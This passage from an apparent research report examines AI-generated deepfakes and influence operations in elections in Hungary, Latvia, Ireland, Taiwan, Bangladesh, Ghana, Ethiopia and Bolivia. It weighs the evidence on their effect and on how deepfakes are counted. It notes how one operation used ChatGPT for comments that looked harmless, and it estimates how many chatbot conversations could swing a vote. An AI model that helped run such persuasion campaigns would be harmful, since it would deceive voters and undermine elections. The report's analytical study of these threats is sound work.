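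The ban on political ads made some difference, even though some ads still got through. Before the ban, in the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz-affiliated advertisers spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta, 87% of all political ad spending on the two companies' platforms in Hungary. Political Capital reports that most paid political ads disappeared after the ban, and that Fidesz could no longer dominate what people saw.

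### Did the Hungarian videos fool or persuade anyone?

Lakmusz thought most of the videos were so recognisable as AI that it didn't fact-check them. A telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians in late March was less reassuring. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that 73% had come across AI-generated political content on social media. Of those who had encountered deepfakes, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% said one had fooled them at some point.

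These figures are measured, but they rely on self-reports. People who took a fake for real won't know to report it, and others may be remembering a video unrelated to the campaign. The survey also doesn't show whether people who believed a video changed their vote.

Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and Fidesz 36.3%. Political Capital concludes that the AI campaign mostly reinforced the views of people who already supported Fidesz. Its best evidence is that most Hungarians didn't believe the videos' main message. The share who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. The claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war was rejected by 62% of Hungarians, though 78% of government supporters accepted it.

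The institute also points out that 90% of respondents considered it entirely unacceptable to use AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may disapprove of a frightening video and still feel more afraid after watching it.

Other explanations for Fidesz's defeat have little to do with AI. Magyar was a credible challenger, voters were angry about living standards and corruption, and he and investigative journalists had warned in advance about smears and Russian operations. It is reasonable to infer that the videos failed, but they may still have affected the margin. Without them, Fidesz might have lost by more, or by less if the videos put voters off.

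### Latvia, October 2026: many warnings, few known fakes

Latvian authorities expected trouble before the parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. The anti-corruption bureau, which oversees campaign spending, didn't rule out deepfakes, according to bb.lv's *Security services predict an increase in information influence from Russia* (2026). SAB, one of the country's three security services, raised the central worry about small languages when it warned that AI was making it cheaper for Russia to produce material for people outside its usual Russian-speaking audience, as bne IntelliNews' *Latvia's security service says Russia could target Baltics as it did Ukraine* reports.

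The state had prepared by making deepfake-style manipulation of political content a crime in mid-2024, according to EU DisinfoLab (2025), a research organisation. For the election itself, the cabinet set up a group in which the election commission, police, anti-corruption bureau, consumer protection agency and others shared information about threats, according to bb.lv's *The risk that Russia may attempt to influence the elections* (2026).

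Latvia's campaign was calmer than expected. Re:Baltica had found no increase in foreign disinformation, and nobody seems to have documented a fake in Latvian that spread nearly as widely as the Slovak recording. In the European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026), Anete Bērzkalne, a disinformation expert at Latvian Radio, describes familiar propaganda claims that the EU treats Latvia as a puppet and that NATO is either too weak to defend the country or too aggressive towards Russia. Aleksejs Rosļikovs, a party leader wanted in Latvia, campaigned from Belarus, but his party missed the 5% needed to enter parliament.

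The United List, the pro-European party of Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs, won 35% of the vote. Latvia First, which Re:Baltica described as a routine user of disinformation, came second with 13%.

Turnout was 51.8%, the lowest for any parliamentary election since independence and much lower than in the 1990s. A small party that wasn't standing had urged people to boycott the vote, arguing that turnout below 50% would make the result illegitimate. The party counted 43,692 supporters on its website, but 12,219 of them were non-citizens, who can't vote. The remaining 31,473 are about 2% of eligible voters, while turnout fell by more than 7 percentage points from 2022. Even if all of them would otherwise have voted, most of the fall must have another cause, unless the campaign also discouraged many people who never signed up.

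The European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity presents Latvia as a country that was prepared and that other EU states can learn from. The preparations may well have helped, but we can't tell from a quiet election, because it would also have been quiet if Russia had judged Latvia a poor target that month, or had tried to interfere and done it badly.

### Ireland, 2025: slow removal in English

Ireland's presidential election is a useful comparison because platforms have more moderators for English than for Slovak or Hungarian. ODIHR, the official European election observers, reported that Ireland had 3,614,450 registered voters (*Ireland Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*, 2026).

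Three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin from the public broadcaster, RTÉ. In it, an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. According to The Journal, an AI Connolly then confirmed this "with great regret", and a fake correspondent said the election was cancelled and her rival Heather Humphreys would become president.

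The story was more plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn from the campaign on 5 October. Whoever made the video knew Irish politics or had at least followed the news, but reports don't identify the person. ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) found that since September the account had released at least two other videos with disinformation about Connolly and the election, so the platforms had had some warning.

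The Facebook video stayed up for almost 12 hours and got nearly 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta removed the account after a newspaper contacted the company. The Journal reported 160,000 views, which may cover several videos. The YouTube version was labelled as AI-generated, but the Facebook version was not. X labelled the deepfakes as manipulated but left them up.

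Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. If both accounts are right, most of the delay came after the authorities knew about the video. The Electoral Commission couldn't order its removal because the government had never brought into force the part of a 2022 law that gave the commission powers over online disinformation. The European Commission had been concerned that those powers conflicted with the DSA.

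Facebook put a warning label on the Slovak recording within about nine hours of Marček's post, even though Slovak has far fewer speakers than English. English didn't guarantee a fast response in the other case, but two cases can't establish a pattern, and a warning label isn't the same as a removal.

*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) describes a broader test with similar results. During the campaign, platforms agreed to prioritize reports from EDMO's Irish branch. The table shows how many reported items led to any action, such as a label or a removal.

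| Type of item | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, mostly photos of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Other election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |

The platforms acted on every photo of a ballot, on which Irish law is clear, but on few of the false claims. YouTube acted on eight of nine items of AI content, TikTok on five of ten, and Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn on none of the seven they received. Meta left up six posts with an invented quotation from a judge, although its Irish fact-checking partner had debunked the quotation.

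Language can't explain this, because the moderators could read every word. O'Brien and Culloty found that platform representatives were unfamiliar with the election and often couldn't explain their decisions. Part of the reason may be that platforms pay too little attention to a small country, but the test has no comparable figures from a large country.

Connolly won easily, with about 914,000 first-preference votes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide*. Krekó and colleagues say the fake video caused significant confusion, but they give no data to support this. If each of its 30,000 Facebook views came from a different voter, those viewers made up less than 1% of the electorate.

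The number of invalid ballots was more unusual, at a record 213,738, or nearly 13% of the total. A social media campaign had urged people to spoil their votes, partly with AI-generated videos. But half of those who did so told pollsters that they disliked the candidates or the lack of choice, a likely reaction when only two of the three people on the ballot were still campaigning.

### What do the six cases have in common?

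Local people made or spread much of this material. Former Slovak officials passed on the recording, Romanian influencers and Moldovan recruits took money to post, and in Hungary a governing party published the videos under its own name. Ireland is a partial exception, since nobody has identified the maker. The English-language videos about Hungary had no local help, and few Hungarians paid attention to them.

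If that pattern is typical, how well a model writes Slovak or Romanian matters less than whether somebody in the country wants to use it. But the leading models handle all the languages in these cases fairly well, so the cases are weak evidence about a country whose language the models still write badly.

The platforms also tended to respond after the content had reached its audience, whether it was in English or Hungarian. Facebook's response to the Slovak recording was among the faster ones, but the video still had most of an afternoon and evening to spread.

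People have also tended to judge how much these campaigns mattered by who won. When the side that benefited won, as in Slovakia and in Romania's first round, commentators called the campaign decisive. When it lost, as in Hungary, they looked for reasons the campaign had failed. But a fake can gain votes for a side that still loses, or have no effect on an election that its side wins. The table labels each of the main causal claims according to the evidence for it.

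| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fake recording decided Slovakia's election | Asserted | Timing and the result |
| The recording didn't decide which Slovak party came first | Inferred | Views compared with the margin |
| TikTok promotion lifted Georgescu to first place | Inferred | Late rise in support, documented payments |
| AI posts changed votes in Moldova | Asserted | No data on votes |
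| Deepfakes fooled over a third of the Hungarians who encountered them | Measured | Self-reports in a survey |
| AI videos won Fidesz few new voters | Inferred | Opinion polls and the result |
| Latvia's preparations stopped interference | Asserted | A calm election |
| The boycott campaign caused little of Latvia's fall in turnout | Inferred | Sign-ups compared with the fall |
| The fake withdrawal caused significant confusion in Ireland | Asserted | No data on viewers |

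## What happened in elections in Africa, Asia and Latin America?

Bangladesh's January 2024 election had two well-known deepfakes. Before the next election, in February 2026, researchers found more than 800 AI-generated videos in 15 days. Technology companies long neglected Bangla, but campaigners can evidently now make synthetic videos in it. In Taiwan, Ghana and Bolivia, the people making AI-generated content worked mostly in Mandarin, English and Spanish. As in Europe, nobody has measured how many votes any of this content changed.

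### Taiwan, January 2024

Taiwan, with about 19.5 million voters, is one of the largest of the smaller democracies. Its main language, Mandarin, is also that of China, its chief foreign adversary, and AI models have an enormous amount of Mandarin text to train on. Language therefore gave Taiwanese voters little protection beyond differences in accent, vocabulary and the style of written characters.

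A month before the vote, most fake videos and recordings still relied on ordinary editing or old footage in a false context, according to Li, in *Seeing is not believing*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. More AI fakes appeared in the final weeks, and Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, describes several:

- In a fake recording, the governing party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, called himself "immoral Lai" and said his own party was full of scandals.
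- An AI presenter claimed that Lai had mistresses and children with them, a rumour about ten years old.
- Other AI presenters read out a document of baseless rumours about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen.
- Rob Wittman, a US congressman, appeared to endorse Lai. Somebody had taken a 2022 interview about Ukraine from a local American station and dubbed it with a synthetic voice.

The Lai recording sounded like him, but it was absurd for a candidate to talk that way. Li thinks the Wittman video was harder to recognise as fake because few Taiwanese knew anything about him. The voice was wrong and the lips sometimes didn't match the words, but viewers had nothing to compare them with. Familiarity with the speaker may protect voters more than fluency in the language.

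The Center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the mistress video. Of these, 98 had made their first posts between September and December 2022, and almost none had posted anything else. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some of them run from Cambodia and Myanmar, boosted the AI videos and shared them in Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. Unlike the former officials in Slovakia who passed on the fake recording to their own followers, these accounts had no such following and had to reach people through existing groups.

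Microsoft attributed another fake, a recording of the businessman Terry Gou, to Storm-1376, a group backed by Beijing. Gou had dropped out of the race in November. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Microsoft said it had never before seen a state-backed group use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election, but judged the effect on audiences to be low, though this judgement was not a measurement of votes. Lai won the election.

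Taiwan could respond better than most countries of its size. It had several organisations working on disinformation, and the Center could send the Lai recording to forensic experts, who concluded that the voice was synthetic. Checking one deepfake still took seven days, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, and a campaign can end before a check that long is finished. In June 2023, Taiwan had also made election deepfakes punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to the Thomson Foundation, a media development charity. Li points out that the makers are hard to find and that their intent is even harder to prove.

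### Bangladesh: from two deepfakes to hundreds

AI-generated disinformation was not widespread in Bangladesh's January 2024 election, according to *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* by Aman, who works at Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that studies disinformation. Bangladesh has well over 100 million voters, so it serves as a large-country comparison for smaller democracies.

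The two deepfakes, made from still photographs and computer-generated voices, showed independent candidates Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum announcing that they had withdrawn and asking people to support someone else. The scripts were very similar, and the two Facebook pages that spread the videos had opened on the same day, so the same people may have been behind both. Many commenters seemed to believe the announcements.

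Nigar won anyway, but Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them, so if they were similar in size, she lost by less than 1% of the electorate. A fake withdrawal could plausibly have cost her that many votes, but nobody can show that it did. A large country can have hundreds of small contests, and some of them will be close.

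Some of the manipulation came from those in power. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) reports that Meta linked a network of inauthentic accounts to the governing Awami League and to a think tank. It also mentions deepfakes and cruder edited videos aimed at political dissidents around the election. A mass uprising brought down the government later in 2024.

For the 2026 election, the count of AI fakes depends heavily on the method:

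| Who counted | What they counted | AI items |
|---|---|---|
| The Daily Star, a newspaper | Items on Facebook before the election | Nearly 97 |
| Nine fact-checking organisations | Political falsehoods they debunked from 11 December to 20 February | 150 |
| Dismislab | Videos from 21 Facebook pages and their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts, 1–15 January | More than 800 |

The first figure comes from Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026), the second from Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, and the third from Islam and Abrar's *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. The third counts some videos more than once because pages reposted them on other platforms. Even allowing for this, it is far higher than the others, partly because fact-checkers look for false claims and many of these videos contained almost none.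 In one, an AI-generated old man in a market says he will vote for the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) because it has promised welfare cards, which may be an accurate account of the party's promise.

The quality had changed too. Viewers now saw invented people in what looked like filmed scenes suited to local politics, rather than a talking photograph. A policewoman in khaki praised the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, and a shopkeeper complained that BNP men ate at his shop without paying. A woman wearing the vermilion and bangles of a married Bengali Hindu promised to meet BNP canvassers with a broom. Researchers could tell the videos were fake because a new scene began about every eight seconds, but some commenters thanked the characters as if they were real. Those comments show that the videos fooled some people, but not how many, or whether any of them changed their vote.

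Much of this material was evidently local. An administrator of one page told Dismislab that they wanted an Islamic party in power and that the pages also earned money. But a think tank quoted in Prothom Alo's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election, mostly from India* traced more than 90% of one set of false claims, about violence against Hindus, to India. That share includes disinformation made without AI. The news agency AFP debunked several fakes, including an AI video of a woman who had lost an arm and begged people not to vote for the BNP. People had shared some of the debunked items tens of thousands of times. Tens of millions of people in India speak Bangla, so the language is no barrier to a campaign from there.

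The platforms did not label most of the videos that Islam and Abrar collected. About 60% of the 576 on Facebook, 94% of the 181 on YouTube and all 50 on TikTok had no AI label. Facebook's labels appeared only in its main app, so people who used a computer or Facebook Lite, a version for cheaper phones and slow connections, didn't see them. The official code of conduct banned AI used with "dishonest intent" but didn't require labels.

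AI was still a minor part of the false material that fact-checkers dealt with. Raso puts it at about 12% of their election cases, while more than half were graphics that imitated a news outlet's design. In the last 48 hours before voting, fact-checkers recorded 95 false claims about the election but only 11 AI fakes. Raso suggests that short rumours are quicker to make and spread than synthetic video. False claims that candidates had withdrawn appeared again, including AI videos of at least two candidates, but most were made without AI. Rahman's *Night of rumours* describes candidates who had to deny the reports publicly or appear live online.

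The increase since 2024 may be partly due to stronger political competition, as well as better technology. The BNP boycotted the 2024 election, so the outcome was hardly in doubt. In 2026 the BNP and Jamaat were competing for power, which gave supporters of both much more reason to make videos. The BNP won the election.

### Ghana, December 2024: accounts that wrote in English

Ghana, with nearly 19 million registered voters, also counts as a smaller democracy. Its official language is English, but most people speak another language at home, such as Akan or Ewe. Dimitriadis (2024) reported in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* that 171 fake accounts on X were using ChatGPT to praise the governing New Patriotic Party and attack its rival. The hashtags listed in the AI Incident Database were in English, including one that called the opposition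 candidate, John Mahama, a liar.

OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes a similar operation in more detail and links it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. It isn't clear whether the same people ran both operations. DigitSol used ChatGPT to write English articles for a supposed youth initiative called Empowering Ghana, which supported the governing party's candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia. The company also used it to write social media posts and replies to them. The operators would ask for 30 short comments praising a policy, and a single account would post all 30.

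The operation looked far more popular than it was. Many of its Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, but OpenAI thinks at most two on each were likely to be genuine. The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which real Ghanaian voters would be unlikely to do. The operation had 1,535 followers on X, where its posts usually got fewer than 100 reactions. Bawumia lost the election, and OpenAI placed the operation in the second-lowest of six impact categories because it was active on several platforms but showed no sign that real people had widely shared its content.

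OpenAI banned the accounts before the election, but the operators kept posting on the website and social media pages until the day after it. They may have had material in reserve or written the rest some other way.

Safeguards are usually strongest in English, but they didn't stop this operation, which wrote in English. A request for 30 comments praising a health policy looks harmless, so there is no reason for a model to refuse it. The company can notice the problem only by watching what an account does over time. The case doesn't show how well ChatGPT would have handled Akan. DigitSol could presumably have found Akan speakers, so it may have chosen English for other reasons, such as the audience on X.

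### Mali: a forecast rather than a case

Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali and Ethiopia to study how AI influence operations might work in countries with armed conflict. Mali has a military government and Ethiopia has about 50 million registered voters, so neither is a smaller democracy, but the two cases show how much politics can change who persuades whom.

The paper by Schroeder and colleagues offers a forecast for Mali and doesn't document an AI campaign there. The army's supporters, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, and foreign governments and contractors already compete to explain the war online. Bloggers and ordinary citizens do much of the reporting, often from places where nobody can check it. Malians abroad also post a lot. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media workers worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security. A fake report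 of a battle could therefore circulate for days before a newsroom was able or willing to deny it.

Most Malians wouldn't see such a fake themselves. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that online claims could reach listeners through talk shows and word of mouth. Those listeners can't see the odd hands or mismatched lips that might have revealed a fake, and a correction on Facebook may never reach them.

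### Ethiopia: a government with its own "media army"

Schroeder and colleagues describe the Ethiopian government's "media army" of paid activists and influencers who coordinate their messages. AI could easily make them more productive. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the government and its supporters, including Ethiopians abroad, used Twitter to present the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. Some messages were aimed at foreign governments, so fluent English mattered as much as fluent Amharic.

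More recently, AI-generated images, videos, voices and songs have promoted Ethiopia's ambition to regain access to the Red Sea, and former officials and pro-government accounts have helped spread them. The state doesn't necessarily make the content. One creator told AFP Fact Check that he used free services such as Gemini and ChatGPT. One of his videos showed Ethiopia's army chief chasing the president of Eritrea down a road. Eritrean accounts replied with an AI video of Ethiopian troops surrendering.

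An AI campaign could tell the same story differently in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English, but Schroeder and colleagues expect it would still need people who know each audience. They add that a model may support an African language even though its training text covers only some of that language's communities, scripts or levels of formality. For instance, a model trained mostly on official Amharic news might write a good press release but miss a coded insult.

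They also state that there is currently no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI systems running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People run many AI-supported personas.
3. AI agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The operations in Ghana and Bangladesh fit the first two levels. That may be enough to make them useful to the people running them. Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that produced more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility among readers.

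### Ethiopia's June 2026 election

Ethiopia voted on 1 June 2026. In May, the fact-checking group MultiFact Check recorded 836 cases of disinformation, up from 709 in April. AI-generated imagery appeared in 318 of the May cases, or 38%, according to its *Monthly Report* (2026). That is about three times the share in Bangladesh, but the two groups chose and classified their cases differently, so the figures don't show that AI was more common in Ethiopia.

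The report also describes networks of accounts that harassed an independent candidate and a human rights lawyer. TikTok and Facebook carried most of the false content, while organisers used Telegram to prepare many of the campaigns. One fake infographic, in Amharic and Tigrinya, supposedly confirmed Sudan's accusation that Ethiopia had taken part in a drone strike on Khartoum's airport. It came almost entirely from Ethiopian accounts, so a fact-checker looking for a foreign source would have missed most of them.

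Other monitors also found AI-generated content. CARD's *Election Related Fact-Checking Report* (2026) documents a false claim of an assault that was illustrated with an AI-generated image. ADDO's *Ethiopia*, a report on disinformation techniques, lists AI-generated content alongside old videos and statements taken out of context. None of them measured the effect on voters.

Any effect of AI propaganda on Ethiopia's election would be hard to find, because so much else restricted voters' choice. Journalists told the Committee to Protect Journalists that censorship and intimidation made it impossible to report properly on the election (*‘Under the shadow of fear’*, 2026). Tigray was excluded from the national vote. HRF's *Africa (Ethiopia)* (2026), a statement by a human rights group, reports that the governing Prosperity Party won 90% of the seats in the federal parliament. In an election like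 this, AI propaganda may matter less for winning votes than for making a victory look popular.

In a smaller case, ChatGPT accounts linked to people in Rwanda wrote batches of partisan comments for X before the country's 2024 election, according to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024). Schroeder and colleagues cite a separate report of a pro-government network there that used AI. OpenAI attributes the comments to individuals in Rwanda, which doesn't show that the government ordered them.

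### Bolivia, 2025: a big language in a small market

Bolivia has about 8 million registered voters, and most of its national politics takes place in Spanish. It elected a president in two rounds, on 17 August and 19 October 2025. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bolivia 2025 Final Report* describes many fake videos and recordings that attributed crimes to politicians or mocked them. Imitations of candidates' voices were especially easy to make.

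Some of the fakes relied on local knowledge. One showed Mariana Prado, a vice-presidential candidate, grimacing as she ate with shoe shiners. Another mocked Eva Copa, the only woman running for president, as *jaira*, a word for "lazy" from the indigenous language Aymara. Copa withdrew, citing political harassment among her reasons. The AI images were only a small part of the abuse, so they can't explain her decision by themselves. But fakes can evidently add to the pressure on a candidate even if they persuade no voters.

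The observers don't identify who made most of the AI content, but they found at least six anonymous Facebook pages that paid to promote defamatory videos, and unofficial accounts that supported the main opposition candidates. The electoral tribunal's social media unit had one official, two consultants and two support staff. It opened 204 cases about disinformation, hate speech and campaign violations, none of which led to a sanction.

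The platforms did little to help. Martínez Elebi (2025), in *Bolivian elections*, reports that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) met platform representatives in March and learned that their policies were already fixed. The UNDP concluded that Bolivia's market was too small to interest them. The electoral tribunal also met Meta without reaching an agreement. Bolivia Verifica, one of two established local fact-checkers, had no arrangement with Meta. Facebook might therefore act on a false post that AFP had checked, but not on one that only Bolivia Verifica had checked.

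Bolivians felt ignored by platforms even though Meta has thousands of Spanish-speaking moderators and models write excellent Spanish. This is some of the better evidence that a country's size matters separately from its language. The evidence would be stronger with comparable accounts from Mexico or Argentina, since platforms may have been slow to respond there too.

No one measured how the fakes affected votes. Rodrigo Paz won the run-off with 55%, although his party's official accounts spent nothing on Meta advertisements in that round, while his opponent's spent at least $45,000. AI fakes targeted his running mate, Edmand Lara, who used live video heavily.

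### What differs from Europe?

Closed messaging apps probably matter more in many of these countries. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on parties that campaigned through WhatsApp in Ghana and Nigeria, and on opposition supporters who organised through it in Zimbabwe. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so moderators can't routinely read them in any language, and hiring more Akan or Bangla speakers would do little to improve moderation of private groups.

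A cloned voice would suit such a group well. A voice note has no picture to reveal that it is fake, the listener doesn't need to be able to read, and the speech could be in a dialect that people rarely write. None of the investigations described here traces a fake voice note from one private group to another. But researchers can collect public TikTok videos far more easily than private messages, so the record may understate the problem.

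Governments and governing parties also appear more often as the likely beneficiaries, as in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Bangladesh in 2024, though Hungary is a European example. Even without AI, they have the advantage of official channels. In Bolivia, ministries and state agencies promoted the outgoing government's achievements in 1,055 of the 4,648 social media posts that EU observers examined. A government that controls official accounts and broadcasters can openly use AI to publish more.

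Some politicians use synthetic versions of themselves openly. In December 2023, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, Imran Khan, addressed an online rally in a cloned voice, with a speech his party had based on his notes. The audience knew the voice was AI, and using it let him campaign when the authorities would not allow him to. The same technique could let any candidate speak to a minority in its own language. Such open uses make a ban on all synthetic voices hard to defend, and give voters one more reason to accept cloned voices as normal.

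Fakes can also make genuine material easier to deny. In Bolivia, fact-checkers confirmed that racist posts attributed to a vice-presidential candidate were authentic, and then complained of harassment. The EU Election Observation Mission to Honduras found at least 11 sophisticated deepfakes before the November 2025 election. It also found Facebook advertisements meant to persuade voters that real posts by Donald Trump endorsing one of the candidates were fake.

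## Are smaller democracies more exposed than large ones?

Smaller democracies are probably cheaper to attack with AI than large ones, and platforms give some of them less attention. But nobody has shown that AI persuasion changes a larger share of their votes. Counting deepfakes can't settle the question, because the counts depend on which countries journalists watch. Changing 10,000 votes matters more in a small country, but shifting 1% of the vote requires reaching the same share of voters in a country of any size.

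### What do the counts of deepfakes show?

Large countries appear to be the main targets by total number of incidents. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found 235 election deepfake incidents in news reports from 46 countries. The United States had 87 of them, or 37%. It also has far more voters than most countries, so the table divides some of the national totals by rounded numbers of registered voters.

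| Country | Incidents | Registered voters (millions) | Incidents per million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Slovakia | 5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Ireland | 3 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Taiwan | 13 | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| United States | 87 | 210 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 48 | 0.2 |
| France | 3 | 49 | 0.06 |
| India | 19 | 970 | 0.02 |
| Hungary | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Latvia | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Small countries now lead the list, but a single incident can put a very small country there. One deepfake would raise Latvia's rate from zero to 0.7 per million, above the American rate.

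Pooling countries gets around this problem. Europe's six largest democracies (Germany, France, the UK, Italy, Spain and Poland) had 17 incidents among roughly 275 million registered voters. About 30 smaller European countries had 21 among roughly 155 million, about twice the rate per voter. But nine of those 21 were in Slovakia and Kosovo, and without them the smaller countries' rate would be 0.08 per million voters, close to the large democracies' 0.06. Per country, the large democracies had about four times as many incidents as the smaller ones. So whether small countries look safer or more exposed depends on whether incidents are counted per country or per voter. Neither rate measures how many people saw the fakes.

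A better dataset comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. Its paper *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, including those where researchers found no use of AI. They recorded 215 incidents, an average of 4.3 per country, and found at least one in 80% of the countries. Media reports described 69% of the incidents as harmful, or about three per country.

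The United States and India had 30 incidents each, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. The other 48 countries averaged 3.2. Belgium, Finland, Lithuania, North Macedonia and Palau were among the countries with the fewest, and those with none mostly had small populations. Dividing by population would reverse this ranking too. Palau has fewer than 20,000 people, so even one incident gives it a rate of more than 50 per million.

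The share of elections affected also depends on what researchers count. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, tracks only AI-generated audio, images and video that attracted some attention. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of elections since autumn 2023. In Surfshark's *Global map* (2025), 33 (38%) of the 87 countries that had held elections since 2023 were affected. That edition left out countries with fewer than a million people, so it couldn't have included Malta or Iceland.

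### Why news reports miss fakes in small languages

A fake enters one of these databases only if somebody notices it, a journalist or fact-checker writes about it, and a researcher finds the article. Suppose two countries have 20 fakes each. In a large English-speaking country, journalists cover 16 and researchers find 12 of the articles. In a small country, journalists cover eight, but only two of the stories appear in English and reach the researchers. The database would show six times as many fakes in the large country, even though both countries had the same number.

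The trackers acknowledge much of this. GMF's *Spitting Images* describes its map as focused on English-language media, with selected examples in other languages. To be included, a deepfake needs international coverage or a fact-check, and the team looks for a second source if only a small local outlet has reported it. But a small newsroom may be the only one that ever covers a fake about a local candidate.

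News organisations also choose which elections to follow. GIJN expected many of them to concentrate on the US, the UK and the EU in 2024. When the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) searched for AI incidents in several countries, the United States had the most articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative* warns that its method favours widely publicised cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the number of fakes and how much from the amount of coverage.

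Local counts suggest that the global databases miss a lot:

- Local politicians and their supporters in Brazil used AI at least 75 times in the six months before the October 2024 municipal elections, according to a study that IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), which combines three databases, has only 79 deepfake incidents of any kind for Brazil in almost seven years.
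- Between February and June 2026, Brazilian researchers found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images, as the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports. Surfshark's election tally has 52 to 74 incidents a year for the whole world.
- Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases during the UK's 2024 election, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. GMF's tracker had four deepfakes for the same election.

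These studies use different definitions, so the gaps don't precisely measure what the databases missed. But they do show that the databases undercount in large countries and even in English. The undercounting is probably worse in languages that few international journalists read. For example, the table shows zero for Hungary, although its governing party posted AI videos that drew hundreds of thousands of views or more. Surfshark may have excluded some of them because viewers could easily tell they were fake, but at least one was realistic.

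Researchers could avoid much of this bias by looking at social media directly. In 2024, a team at LSE set up dummy accounts in Belgium, France, the UK and the US, followed prominent left- and right-wing users, and checked the feeds every day for visual misinformation. Doing the same in Estonian and Latvian would give counts that don't depend on newspaper coverage.

### How many conversations would it take to swing a vote?

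Suppose a conversation with a chatbot shifts vote choice by 5 percentage points and a third of that shift lasts until election day. Every 100 conversations then produce about 1.7 lasting votes, so 10,000 lasting votes take 600,000 conversations.

| | 1.5 million voters | 150 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations needed for 10,000 votes | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of voters who must take part | 40% | 0.4% |
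| Conversations needed to shift 1% of voters | 900,000 | 90 million |
| Share of voters who must take part | 60% | 60% |

The last row is the same for both countries because the number of voters cancels out. The share who must take part is the desired shift divided by the lasting effect of a conversation, or 1% divided by 1.67%. A campaign in a smaller electorate needs fewer conversations, but the average voter is no easier to reach or persuade.

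The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each conversation is with a different person, who then votes. If only half of them vote, the campaign needs twice as many conversations.
- The 5 points measure the effect of one chatbot compared with no political conversation, not the gap between two opposing chatbots, as in Canada and Poland.
- A third of the effect lasts. This is close to what two American studies found after five or six weeks, but nobody has measured it in a small language.
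- People who agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot are as persuadable as people who take part in a paid survey.
- The other side doesn't respond with chatbots of its own, and the people persuaded don't go on to persuade anyone else.

A fixed budget can shift a larger share of the vote in a small country. If 600,000 conversations led 10,000 people to switch sides, the margin would change by 20,000 votes. That is 1.3% of the vote in a country where 1.5 million people vote, but 0.013% where 150 million do. If winning margins were equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 20 percentage points, those conversations could reverse the result of about one election in 15 in the small country and one in 1,500 in the large one.

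A few thousand people can also decide the election in a large country that votes by state or district. George W. Bush won the US presidency in 2000 by 537 votes in Florida. An attacker would gain more by changing the result in a large country, but would still have to guess in advance where the vote will be close.

### Very few people choose to talk politics with a chatbot

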